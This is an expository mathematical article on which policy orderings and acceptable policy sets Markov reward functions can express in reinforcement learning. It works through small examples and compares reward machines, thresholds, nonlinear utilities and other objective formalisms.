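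Visit counts often fail the condition, but the formula still gives an upper bound. If a reward table produces a strict order, there is a positive gap between neighbours, so the table still produces that order after a small enough movement of the points. Since there are only finitely many orders, we can move the points slightly into general position without losing any of them. The formula counts the orders of the moved points, so the original points have at most that many. Edelman (2002), in *Ordering points by linear functionals*, proved the same upper bound for arbitrary sets of points by other means. Lower bounds are much harder, except in the plane, where the number of orders is twice the number of different slopes among the segments joining the points.

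Three states with two actions each give eight deterministic policies, and their visit counts have at most three dimensions. Rewards can produce at most 646 of the 40,320 strict orders of these policies, or about 1.6 per cent.

The number is always lower than 646, because these eight policies are never in general position. Fixing the action in one state leaves four policies that differ only in the other two states, and those four lie in a plane. There are six such groups, one for each state and action, like the faces of a cube.

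We can count the orderings each face rules out by drawing the reward directions on a sphere, where each wall is a great circle. By Euler's formula, the number of regions is 2 plus the sum, over all points where circles cross, of one less than the number of circles through that point. Four policies form six pairs, so there are six circles.

- If the four vectors do not lie in a plane, each of the four triples of policies gives two opposite points where three circles cross. Each of the three ways to split the policies into two pairs gives two points where two circles cross. Together they contribute $2 \times (4 \times 2 + 3 \times 1) = 22$.
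- If the four vectors lie in a plane, a reward at right angles to the plane makes all four tie, so all six circles pass through the same two opposite points. They contribute $2 \times 5 = 10$.

Each face therefore costs 12 orders, and six faces cost 72, which brings the limit down to 574. Further coincidences can only lower it.

The share of strict orders that a reward can produce shrinks quickly as environments grow. Four states with two actions give 16 deterministic policies in four dimensions. By Cover's formula, rewards can produce at most 437,040 strict orders of these policies, about one in 48 million of all strict orders. With 20 states and two actions, there are about a million deterministic policies. Rewards can produce fewer than $10^{241}$ strict orders of them, but the total number of strict orders has nearly six million digits.

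### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has its own reward, and a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Like the three-state environment, this one has eight deterministic policies in three dimensions, but it allows far fewer orderings of them.

Suppose first that every reward is positive, with the attic worth least and the kitchen most. Cleaning nothing is then the worst policy, followed by cleaning only the attic and then only the bedroom. The best policy is cleaning all three rooms, followed by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen and then the attic and kitchen. The two remaining policies, cleaning only the kitchen and cleaning the attic and bedroom, can come in either order, so there are two possible orders overall. The three rooms can be ranked by value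 in six ways, which makes 12 possible orders when every reward is positive. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which Skalse and colleagues use as an example, the kitchen ties with the other two rooms together, so these rewards lie on the border between two orders.

If the rewards can also be negative, there are 96 orders. A negative reward for cleaning a room has the same effect on the order as a positive reward for leaving it alone, so each of the eight combinations of signs gives 12 orders. No order appears twice, because cleaning only one room ranks above "clean nothing" if that room's reward is positive and below it if the reward is negative.

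The eight points form a box, and its parallel edges account for the difference between 96 and 574. If adding the attic improves one cleaning plan, it improves every plan without the attic by the same amount. A three-state environment with a discount factor of 0 has the same structure when the agent can start in any state, so it also allows 96 orders. With a positive discount factor, a choice in one state can change how often the agent visits the others, so the edges need not be parallel.

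*Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, Maclagan's paper on algebra and comparative probability, counts such orders for larger numbers of rooms. With positive rewards, there are 336 orders for four rooms and 61,920 for five. Allowing rewards of either sign multiplies the count by 2 for every room, so four rooms have 5,376 orders of the 16 policies. The same factor appears in *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

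An order is consistent if a set of rooms that ranks above another stays above it when the robot also cleans a further room in both cases. In 1951 the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti raised the equivalent of the question whether every consistent order can come from rewards, but for probabilities. With up to four rooms, every strict, consistent order that puts "clean nothing" last comes from some set of positive rewards. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that this is not true with five rooms. Of every 546 such orders, 30 have no rewards that produce them.

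Maclagan gives an example that includes these four comparisons, with the rooms numbered 1 to 5:

- rooms 1 and 2 above room 4;
- rooms 1 and 4 above rooms 2 and 3;
- rooms 2 and 4 above rooms 1 and 5;
- rooms 3 and 5 above rooms 1, 2 and 4.

Rooms 1, 2 and 4 each appear twice among the better sets and twice among the worse ones, and rooms 3 and 5 appear once on each side. Whatever reward each room gives, the better sets therefore have the same total reward as the worse sets, so the four comparisons cannot all hold.

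## Asking for less than a full ordering

Most strict orders of a long list of policies are out of reach, but a designer often needs less than a complete order. More modest demands include:

- one best policy, with the rest in any order;
- an acceptable set whose members rank above every other policy but may differ in return;
- an acceptable set whose members all tie for the best return;
- an ordering in which some policies tie.

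Demands that include ties are stronger than they look, because each tie is an equation the reward must satisfy, and some ties force others.

### One best policy

A designer can make any deterministic policy the best by penalising every action that policy does not take. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call the problem "rather trivial" if a task only specifies one such policy.

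Randomised policies are different because, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes, every reward function has a deterministic policy among its best. A randomised policy can therefore at most tie with a deterministic one. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, Skalse and Abate note that no Markov reward makes "play each with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

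Naming the best policy also doesn't determine the order of the rest. In the two-state environment, the reward tables 0, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 3, 2, 0 both make $\pi_{10}$ the best policy, but the runner-up is $\pi_{11}$ under the first table and $\pi_{00}$ under the second. Because training may not find the best policy, Skalse and Abate define a task as an ordering of all policies.

### Acceptable sets in two versions

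A designer can specify a set of acceptable policies instead of a single best one. Abel and colleagues distinguish two versions of this task. In the range version, every acceptable policy must have a higher return than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies may differ in return. In the equal version, the acceptable policies must also all have the same return. A reward that satisfies the equal version also satisfies the range version, but Abel and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 that some sets can be expressed only in the range version.

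Suppose the designer of the two-state environment accepts every deterministic policy except $\pi_{11}$. A reward of 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, in either state, gives a return of 2 to $\pi_{00}$, 1 to both $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$, and 0 to $\pi_{11}$, so all three acceptable policies beat $\pi_{11}$. But no reward function can make the three equally good and still better than $\pi_{11}$. The previous section's equation, $J(\pi_{00}) + J(\pi_{11}) = 1.5\,J(\pi_{01}) + 0.5\,J(\pi_{10})$, shows that if all three earn $c$, then $\pi_{11}$ earns $c$ too.

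The visit counts of the four policies are the corners of a kite in the plane, and points with equal return lie on a straight line across it. A line can separate one corner from the other three, which is enough for the range version. But no line passes through three corners of a kite, so three policies can tie only if the return is the same everywhere in the plane, and then all four tie.

Abel and colleagues prove their proposition with a similar environment of two states and two actions. They claim in the proof that a tie between $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$, the policies that take different actions in the two states, is enough to give the unacceptable policy the same return. This claim is too strong, because a designer can freely choose the returns of three deterministic policies with different visit counts. The reward above, for example, gives $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$ a return of 1 and $\pi_{11}$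 a return of 0. The unacceptable policy must have the same return as the acceptable policies only when all three of them are tied.

Skalse and Abate give a general rule for the equal version. A set of policies is the complete set of best policies under some reward function exactly when there is a list of allowed actions for each state such that the set contains every policy that takes only allowed actions, and no others. Given such a list, a penalty of 1 for every other action produces the set. Conversely, any combination of optimal actions is optimal, for the same reason that the same-action task is ruled out, so the optimal actions in each state form such a list.

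Skalse and Abate state the rule for all environments, but it holds only if every policy reaches every state. Otherwise, an optimal policy that never enters a certain room could take any action there and still be optimal, while the same may not be true of an optimal policy that does enter the room.

In the two-state environment, every policy reaches both states, so the rule applies. Each state has three possible lists of allowed actions (either action alone, or both), which gives nine acceptable sets for the equal version. These are the four single policies, the four pairs that differ in one state, and the set of all four. The range version adds the four sets of three. Of the 15 nonempty sets of policies, only the two pairs that differ in both states are impossible in both versions.

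### A condition for good and bad lists

Suppose a designer lists some good policies and some bad ones, and may leave others off both lists. The designer wants a reward table and a threshold $c$ such that every good policy earns at least $c$ and every bad policy earns less. For finite lists, this is the range version. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a table and threshold to exist, and the condition also covers randomised policies.

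The lists are non-degenerate ("consistent" in Miura's paper) if no good policy has the same visit counts as a bad one. A suitable reward and threshold can't exist without this, because policies with the same visit counts always tie, but it is not sufficient. They exist exactly when the convex hull of the good policies' visit counts shares no point with the convex hull of the bad policies' visit counts. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one.

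If the hulls share a point, some mixture of good policies earns the same as some mixture of bad ones under every reward, so no threshold can separate the two lists. Otherwise, let $x$ in the good hull and $y$ in the bad hull be as close together as possible. The table $R = x - y$ then gives every good policy a higher return than every bad one, by the nearest-point argument used earlier to construct a reward for an ordering.

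Four cases in the two-state environment show how the condition works:

- **Good: $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$. Bad: $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$.** The hulls are the diagonals of the kite. They cross at the visit counts of "stay with probability ¾", so no reward works.
- **Good: $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$. Bad: $\pi_{10}$ and $\pi_{11}$.** The hulls are opposite sides of the kite and do not meet. A penalty of 1 for taking action 1 in state 0 gives both good policies 0 and the bad ones −1 and −0.5.
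- **Good: $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$. Bad: "stay with probability ¾".** The lists are non-degenerate, but the bad policy lies on the line between the good ones, so no reward works.
- **Good: $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$. Bad: the uniformly random policy.** The hulls do not meet. A penalty of 1 for each change of state gives the good policies −0.5 and the random policy −1.

A threshold separates good policies from bad ones only among those on the lists. For example, the earlier reward gives 1 for action 0. If $\pi_{11}$ is the only bad policy and the threshold is 0.5, a policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.7 in each state earns 0.6 and passes, although it behaves much like $\pi_{11}$.

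### Checking only the neighbouring policies

An acceptable set may contain two policies while the environment has a million others. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues avoids most of the comparisons by using only the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. It has five steps:

1. List the fringe.
2. Compute the visit counts of the acceptable policies and the fringe policies.
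3. For the equal version, require all acceptable policies to have the same return.
4. Require every acceptable policy to beat every fringe policy by at least $\varepsilon$.
5. Maximise $\varepsilon$ by linear programming, and read the result in the same way as for an ordering.

The fringe is enough because of policy improvement. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some state raises its return. Repeating this leads from any policy to an optimal one, with the return rising at every step. A rising path that starts at an acceptable policy cannot leave the acceptable set, because it would have to step onto the fringe, where every policy earns less. Some optimal policy is therefore acceptable. All the other optimal policies are acceptable too, since the return could not rise along a path from an unacceptable policy that was already optimal.

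A designer can change any optimal policy into any other, one state at a time, using only optimal policies along the way, and this path cannot include a fringe policy. So a rising path from an unacceptable policy always ends in the acceptable set, which it enters from a fringe policy. The unacceptable policy earns no more than that fringe policy, and therefore less than every acceptable one.

Abel and colleagues bound the size of the fringe by $|A|$ times the number of acceptable policies. This bound is too low because each policy has $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours. With 20 states and two actions, for example, two acceptable policies have at most 40 fringe policies between them. The algorithm still runs in polynomial time.

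By the same argument, a reward function can realise an acceptable set only if you can get from any member to any other by changing one action at a time without leaving the set. In a summary for general readers, Abel and colleagues describe a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. These two policies differ in many cells, so no reward function can rank just the two of them above all others.

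If a set contains two policies, they must therefore differ in exactly one state. The two versions then coincide, because penalising every action that neither policy takes makes both policies best.

The problem becomes harder if the designer wants to change an existing reward as little as possible. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) studies the case where every nearly optimal deterministic policy under the new reward must avoid certain actions in certain states and still perform well under the old reward. The paper proves that even approximating the smallest such change is NP-hard.

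### How often random acceptable sets are possible

Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly drawn transition probabilities. For each data point, they drew 200 sets and recorded what fraction a reward could realise. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of policies in each set, and the set's "spread", which measures how much its policies differ. To control the spread, they started from one policy and flipped a biased coin in each state to decide whether the next policy got a random action there.

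The fractions were below one in nearly all cases. The range version succeeded more often than the equal version, and the fraction fell as the sets became larger or more spread out. These trends may be specific to the environments tested.

The rules above give exact fractions to compare with these results, if each of the 81 deterministic policies reaches every state.

| Size of the acceptable set | Possible sets | Equal version | Range version |
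|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,240 | 324 (10%) | 324 (10%) |
| 3 | 85,320 | 108 (0.13%) | 2,052 (2.4%) |

For sets of three, the equal version requires that the policies between them take all three actions in one state and agree everywhere else. The range version also allows a policy and two of its neighbours, each differing from it in a different state. Heavy penalties on the actions that none of the three takes leave only four policies in contention, and a reward can then rank the fourth below the other three, as in the kite.

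The appendix says that the sampled sets have size two unless stated otherwise, but also that their size is a random number between one and the number of policies. This affects how to read the plots, because the two versions being compared always agree on pairs, so any real difference between them must come from larger sets.

A reward can realise fewer pairs as the spread increases. If the coin replaces an action with probability 0.1, choosing uniformly from the three actions, about 98 per cent of pairs differ in at most one state, and a reward can realise them. This share falls to 59 per cent at a probability of 0.5 and to 11 per cent at 1. The rule for the equal version does not include the discount factor or the transition probabilities. As long as every policy reaches every state, these can make the gap $\varepsilon$ too small for a solver to detect, but a set that a reward can realise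 remains realisable.

Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward designed this way. They used the grid world with a goal and a fire, and made each move slip sideways with probability 0.35. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, an agent following them makes a safe sideways move and relies on slipping to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained the agent 50 times, each time for 250 episodes of ten steps, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state.

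With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close but did not match either policy exactly. The experiment scored agents by their similarity to the acceptable policies, which favoured the designed reward. The result is evidence that an agent can easily learn from such a reward in a small grid, but not that cautious policies are better, and Abel and colleagues do not claim that they are.

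### Turning strict preferences into ties

A designer may want to drop distinctions that do not matter. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function $R_2$ a simplification of $R_1$ on a set of policies if it keeps all the ties of $R_1$, reverses none of its strict preferences, and turns at least one of them into a tie. A simplification is trivial if it ties all the policies.

In the two-state environment, let $R(0,0) = 0$, $R(0,1) = 3$, $R(1,0) = 2$ and $R(1,1) = x$. The returns are

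$$J(\pi_{00}) = 1, \quad J(\pi_{01}) = x, \quad J(\pi_{11}) = 1.5 + 1.5x, \quad J(\pi_{10}) = 5.$$

At $x = 2$ this is the earlier table for the strict order $\pi_{00} < \pi_{01} < \pi_{11} < \pi_{10}$. Lowering $x$ keeps this order until $x = 1$, where $\pi_{01}$ ties with $\pi_{00}$. The table 0, 3, 2, 1 therefore gives the simplification $\pi_{00} = \pi_{01} < \pi_{11} < \pi_{10}$. Raising $x$ to 7/3 gives another simplification, in which $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{10}$ tie at 5.

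The two middle policies, $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{11}$, cannot tie in this way. If both earned $m$, the equation for the four returns would give $J(\pi_{00}) = (m + J(\pi_{10}))/2$. That would put $\pi_{00}$ halfway between the tied pair and $\pi_{10}$, so it would rank above one of them instead of last, unless all four returns were equal.

Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues tells a designer when a non-trivial simplification exists. Let $D$ be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the policies' visit counts. For each group of tied policies, subtract one member's visit counts from those of the others, and let $k$ be the number of linearly independent vectors among all these differences. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

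$$k \le D - 2.$$

Only the component of the reward along the flat space affects the order, and this component is a vector with $D$ dimensions. To keep the existing ties, the vector must stay perpendicular to $k$ independent directions, which leaves $D - k$ dimensions. If at least two remain, the designer can rotate the vector to the opposite direction without shrinking it to zero or breaking a tie, and can stop at the first new tie. If only one remains, the designer can change only the vector's length or sign, so the next tie comes when the vector is zero and all the policies are equal.

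The kite has $D = 2$. A strict order has $k = 0$, so it has a non-trivial simplification. The table 0, 3, 2, 1 has one tied pair, so $k = 1$ and no further simplification is possible.

As printed, the theorem uses the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors where it should use the dimension of the flat space, as its proof does. That number is 3 for the kite, which would wrongly imply that a further simplification exists. Corollary 3 needs the same correction. It states that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever there are at least two policies and all their returns differ. Like the paper's earlier theorem about finite sets of policies, this is true only if the visit counts do not all lie on one line.

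The cleaning robot allows a longer series of simplifications. Rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for the attic, bedroom and kitchen put its eight policies in strict order, with $D = 3$. Suppose the designer does not care about the attic as long as the robot cleans the other two rooms. As Skalse and colleagues note, this single tie forces the attic's reward to zero, so the attic stops mattering in every other case too. The designer can simplify again, for example by setting the bedroom's reward to zero so that only the kitchen counts. Setting the kitchen's reward to zero at the start would not be a simplification, because cleaning only the attic would then beat cleaning only the kitchen.

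### Which demand suits which purpose

The two-state environment gives a rough idea of what each demand costs.

| Demand on the four deterministic policies | Possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One best policy | 4 of 4 | The order of the other three |
| Acceptable set, range version | 13 of 15 | The order within each group |
| Acceptable set, equal version | 9 of 15 | The order of the unacceptable policies |
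| Strict order | 12 of 24 | Only the sizes of the gaps |
| Order with at least one tie | 13 of 51 | Only the sizes of the gaps |

Naming one best policy is enough if the designer can reliably find the optimum, as with exact planning in a small, known environment. If training may stop short of the optimum, the range version is usually a better choice, ideally with a large gap $\varepsilon$. Any deterministic policy that earns more reward than the best unacceptable one is then acceptable, even if it is not optimal. A designer who also cares which unacceptable policy the agent ends up with needs at least a partial ordering.

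The equal version suits rules such as "never do this here", because the designer can write them as allowed actions without listing any policies. It also avoids favouring one acceptable policy over another. But a small error in one reward can break the tie between acceptable policies, so a designer who does not need exact equality should use the range version.

For the same reason, when a designer is indifferent between two policies, it is usually better to leave them uncompared than to require a tie. Suppose the designer of the two-state environment wants $\pi_{10}$ first and $\pi_{00}$ last, and does not mind how $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{11}$ compare. No reward function works if the designer requires those two to tie, but the table 0, 3, 2, 2 works if the designer leaves them uncompared.

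## What to change when no reward function works

A certificate of impossibility identifies the comparisons that conflict, but it doesn't tell the designer how to resolve them. The right change depends on what the policies share: the same runs, the same visit counts, or only an average. Three more flexible kinds of objective are available:

- **A reward on histories** gives every run a number that may depend on everything in the run, and scores a policy by its average.
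- **Several rewards with thresholds** accept a policy if its expected return reaches a set level under each of several Markov rewards.
- **A function of visit counts** scores a policy by applying any formula, linear or not, to $F(\pi)$.

The table shows which alternatives can produce some rankings that no Markov reward can. With thresholds, "above" means that the higher policies pass and the lower ones fail. The coin flip chooses between $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ at the start, and the discount factor is 0.5.

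| Wanted ranking | Reward on histories | Several rewards with thresholds | Function of visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy above another that differs only in unreached states | no | no | no |
| $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ above $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$ | yes | yes | yes |
| "Stay with probability ¾" above $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ | yes | yes | yes |
| "Stay with probability ¾" below $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ | yes | no | yes |
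| The coin flip above $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ | no | yes | yes |
| The coin flip below $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ | no | no | yes |
| "Stay with probability ¾" above the coin flip | yes | no | no |

### Policies that produce the same runs

If two policies differ only in states that neither one reaches, they produce the same runs with the same probabilities, so they get equal scores under all three kinds of objective. To rank one above the other, the designer has to change the environment or the standard of comparison.

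The designer can change the environment by starting some runs in the unreached states. If a share $p$ of runs starts there, the two policies still behave identically in the other runs, so with rewards in $[-1, 1]$ their returns can differ by at most $2p/(1-\gamma)$. For $p = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ this is 0.04, as small as the lead of "stay with probability 0.74" in an earlier section. The new starts also change the visit counts of the other policies, so the designer has to test the whole list again.

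The other option is to compare policies from every state, including those they never reach. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, defines an optimal policy this way, as one that does at least as well as every other policy from each state. The comparison then includes what a delivery robot would do in a room it never enters. However, one policy may be better from some states and worse from others, so this standard often leaves two policies unranked.

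A designer may also care about what the agent *could* do, as in Skalse and Abate's example, "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, a Markov reward is enough, because the designer can penalise every state from which the agent cannot return. But those states differ between environments, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward expresses such a task in all environments.

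### Rewards that depend on the history

The same-action task is different because its four policies produce different runs. In the two-state environment, $\pi_{01}$ never changes state and $\pi_{10}$ changes state at every step. $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ change state at the first step in half of their runs, and never change state after that. A reward of 1 for staying in a state immediately after moving into it gives $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ a return of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ each, and gives the other two policies 0.

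This reward depends on the previous step, so it is not Markov, but a reward machine can produce it. A reward machine is an automaton that runs alongside the environment. Subramani and colleagues define it as having a finite set of machine states, a rule that updates the machine state after each step, and a Markov reward function for each change of machine state. The example needs two machine states, "the last step was a move" and "the last step was not a move".

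To optimise the reward, the designer can treat each pair of environment state and machine state as one enlarged state. The reward is Markov in these pairs, so standard algorithms apply. The drawback is that there can be many pairs. With 400 environment states and 5 actions, a machine that records the last four actions needs $5^4 = 625$ states, which makes 250,000 pairs.

Enlarging the state also adds new policies, and one of them may do better than the policies the designer wanted. Consider the policy "move once, then stay". Between them, $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ produce exactly the same runs as $\pi_{01}$ and "move once, then stay", so under every reward on histories

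$$J(\pi_{00}) + J(\pi_{11}) = J(\pi_{01}) + J(\text{move once, then stay}).$$

A history-based reward can put the four listed policies in the wanted order. But if $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ both rank above $\pi_{01}$, "move once, then stay" must rank above all three, so an agent that can remember whether it has moved will not learn either of the two acceptable policies.

A reward machine can also separate "stay with probability ¾" from the coin flip, which has the same visit counts but changes state at most once per run. Both average 0.5 discounted changes of state, but under "stay with probability ¾" the first change accounts for only 0.4 of that. A reward of 1 for every change after the first therefore gives "stay with probability ¾" a return of 0.1, while the coin flip, $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ get 0. A penalty of 1 instead ranks "stay with probability ¾" below the other three.

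The guard robot shows why the designer should check such a reward against policies that are not on the list. A reward of 1 each time the robot changes gates gives 0.5 to the random patrol and 0 to each single-gate patrol, as the designer wanted. But a robot that always alternates between the gates earns 1, and an intruder can predict it perfectly.

Under any reward on histories, the coin flip still earns the average of what $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ earn, so it can't rank above both or below both.

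### Several rewards with thresholds

A designer who only needs to separate good policies from bad ones can use more than one Markov reward and set a minimum return for each. In the two-state environment, the discounted number of changes of state is 0 for $\pi_{01}$, 0.5 for $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$, and 2 for $\pi_{10}$. One reward gives 1 for each change, with a minimum return of 0.25. The other gives −1 for each change, with a minimum return of −1. Only $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ meet both minimums.

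Miura applies the same idea to the version of the task in which the agent must take different actions in the two states, and proves a general condition for when it works. Suitable rewards and thresholds exist exactly when no bad policy's visit counts lie in the convex hull of the good policies' visit counts. A single reward works only if that hull doesn't intersect the convex hull of the bad policies' visit counts.

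For deterministic policies, this condition holds whenever no good policy has the same visit counts as a bad one, because each deterministic policy is a corner of the solid shape that the visit counts fill. For randomised policies, the condition explains the asymmetry in the table. A mixture of two policies can meet the thresholds when neither policy does, but a mixture of two good policies always meets them.

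Miura shows that one reward per bad policy is enough, though often fewer will do. The paper gives no algorithm, but for each bad policy the designer can solve a small linear programme to find a reward that separates it from all the good ones. This can take a lot of computation if there are a million bad policies.

Once the designer has chosen the rewards, a linear programme can easily find a policy that passes in a known environment, because the thresholds and the flow equations are all linear in the visit counts. The policy may be one the designer never considered, such as "stay with probability ¾", which also makes 0.5 discounted changes. The thresholds don't rank the policies that pass, so the designer may want to choose among them by maximising another reward.

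### Nonlinear functions of several rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent several rewards and combines them by some rule. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward orders all policies as the rule does, then some weighted sum of the rewards does so too. They apply this to four natural rules:

- compare policies by the most important reward first, and use the others only to break ties;
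- maximise the worst of the expected returns;
- count how many returns reach their thresholds;
- maximise one return once another has reached a threshold.

Except in degenerate cases, no Markov reward can reproduce any of these four orderings over all policies.

Ordering a short list of policies is easier than ordering all of them. Suppose the designer of the two-state environment wants as few changes of state as possible and, among policies that tie, as many uses of action 1 as possible. This puts the deterministic policies in the order $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{10}$ from best to worst. A penalty of 1 per change of state plus a reward of 0.1 per use of action 1 gives them returns of 0.1, −0.3, −0.5 and −1.9, which is the same order. For any finite list, a small enough weight on the tie-breaking reward gives the right order, but no weight does so for all policies, because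 some differ by arbitrarily little in the more important reward.

Maximising the lowest of several returns can rank a mixture of policies above both its parts, which no reward on histories can do. The effect depends on whether the designer takes the lowest return before or after averaging over runs. Rodriguez-Soto describes both options, scalarised expected returns (average first, then apply the rule) and expected scalarised returns (apply the rule to each run, then average). For the guard robot, let the two returns be the discounted numbers of inspections of the north and south gates.

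| Patrol | Average inspections (north, south) | Smaller of the two averages | Average of the smaller number per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| North only | 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once, then keep to that gate | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose a gate at random at each step | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| North once, then south forever | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

(For the random patrol, a run's discounted number of north inspections is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so the smaller of the two numbers averages 0.5.)

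Rodriguez-Soto recommends averaging over runs before applying the rule when the user cares about many repetitions, as a commuter does with travel times. A patient who chooses a medical treatment once should instead apply the rule to each run. This gives a reward on histories, so a coin toss between two policies can no longer rank above both of them.

Nonlinear rules can also leave the designer without a best policy. Rodriguez-Soto proves that this can happen even if the rule strictly increases in every return. Suppose the guard's score is the number of north inspections, plus a tenth of the number of south inspections, plus 1 if there are any south inspections. Making south inspections rarer always raises the score, but eliminating them loses the bonus, so there is no best patrol.

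If the rule is differentiable, Skalse and Abate suggest following its gradient. For a rule $U(J_1, \dots, J_k)$, the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta U = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\, \nabla_\theta J_i.$$

At each step, the agent improves its policy as if it had a single reward, the weighted sum $\sum_i (\partial U/\partial J_i)\, R_i$. The weights change as the policy changes. In the guard example, a smoothed version of "maximise the worst return" would put more weight on whichever gate the current policy neglects.

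### One run or many

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, study objectives that can be any function of visit counts, such as exploring as evenly as possible or matching a demonstrator's visit counts. When such an objective applies to average visit counts, some stationary policy always does as well as any policy with memory, because memory adds no new averages.

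But when the objective applies to each run separately, Santos and colleagues prove that the best policy may have to depend on the time, and sometimes on the whole history. In the last column of the guard table, for example, the time-dependent patrol "north once, then south forever" scores 1, and every stationary patrol scores less.

Santos and colleagues turn the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process by adding the visit counts so far to the state. This makes the state space huge, so they plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates runs from the current state and concentrates on the most promising actions. Their method did better than the baselines in their experiments.

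They also prove that planning only $H$ steps ahead loses at most $8L\gamma^H$, where $L$ measures how sharply the objective changes with the visit counts (scaled to sum to one). With $L = 1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, planning 64 steps ahead keeps the loss below 0.01.

### Aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate give the example of a designer who prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such a preference with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of return, the guaranteed 5 has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

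Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard risk-averse utilities and discount factors of at least 0.5, no new Markov reward has a return that equals the utility of the original return in every run. More generally, if two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

The paper leaves open whether the theorem needs its exact condition on the discount factor, but some such condition is necessary. For example, with a discount factor of 0.1 and three actions with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, all later rewards together are worth at most $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, so the first step at which two runs earn different rewards decides which is better. Changing 0.5 to 0.8 preserves the order of all runs, but the new return is not a multiple of the old one plus a constant.

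The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, even those the environment rules out. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can express any utility of the return if the environment is shaped like a tree, because each state then determines the whole history. In other environments, a reward that depends on the history can express risk aversion if it equals the increase in utility at each step. A reward machine can give this reward exactly only if it has finitely many different totals to track.

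### Comparing seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms for specifying an objective. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of stationary policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

They single out five formalisms that can each express an ordering that none of the other four can. The examples below illustrate the differences.

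| Formalism | How it scores a policy | An ordering it can produce | An ordering it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Average return, with rewards that depend on the machine state | $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ above $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$ | All policies that eventually reach a goal tied above those that never do |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a run satisfies a logical formula | Policies that eventually reach a goal above those that never do | Three deterministic policies in strict order when nothing is random |
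| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Policies that eventually settle in a good state above those that never do | One policy above another that differs only in the first few steps |
| Regularised reward | Return minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities | The random patrol above both single-gate patrols | $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ above $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{10}$ |
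| Function of one expected return | Any function of $J$ | Policies that achieve an outcome at least half the time, all tied, above the rest | The uniformly random policy as the only best policy in the two-state environment |

Reward machines cannot produce the goal ordering in the first row because their scores change continuously with the policy, while the chance of eventually reaching the goal can jump. An agent that never leaves its starting state has no chance of reaching the goal, but one that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step may be certain to reach it eventually. Regularised rewards fail on the same-action task because the penalty for a deterministic policy depends only on the action and so acts as a Markov reward.

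Some equivalences between the more expressive formalisms depend on unrealistic assumptions. Applying an arbitrary function to a run's return is as expressive as scoring runs directly, but only because the designer can choose rewards that give every run a different return, which requires unlimited numerical precision. Combining several expected returns can express any function of visit counts, but may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With 400 states and 5 actions, that would be 800,000 rewards.

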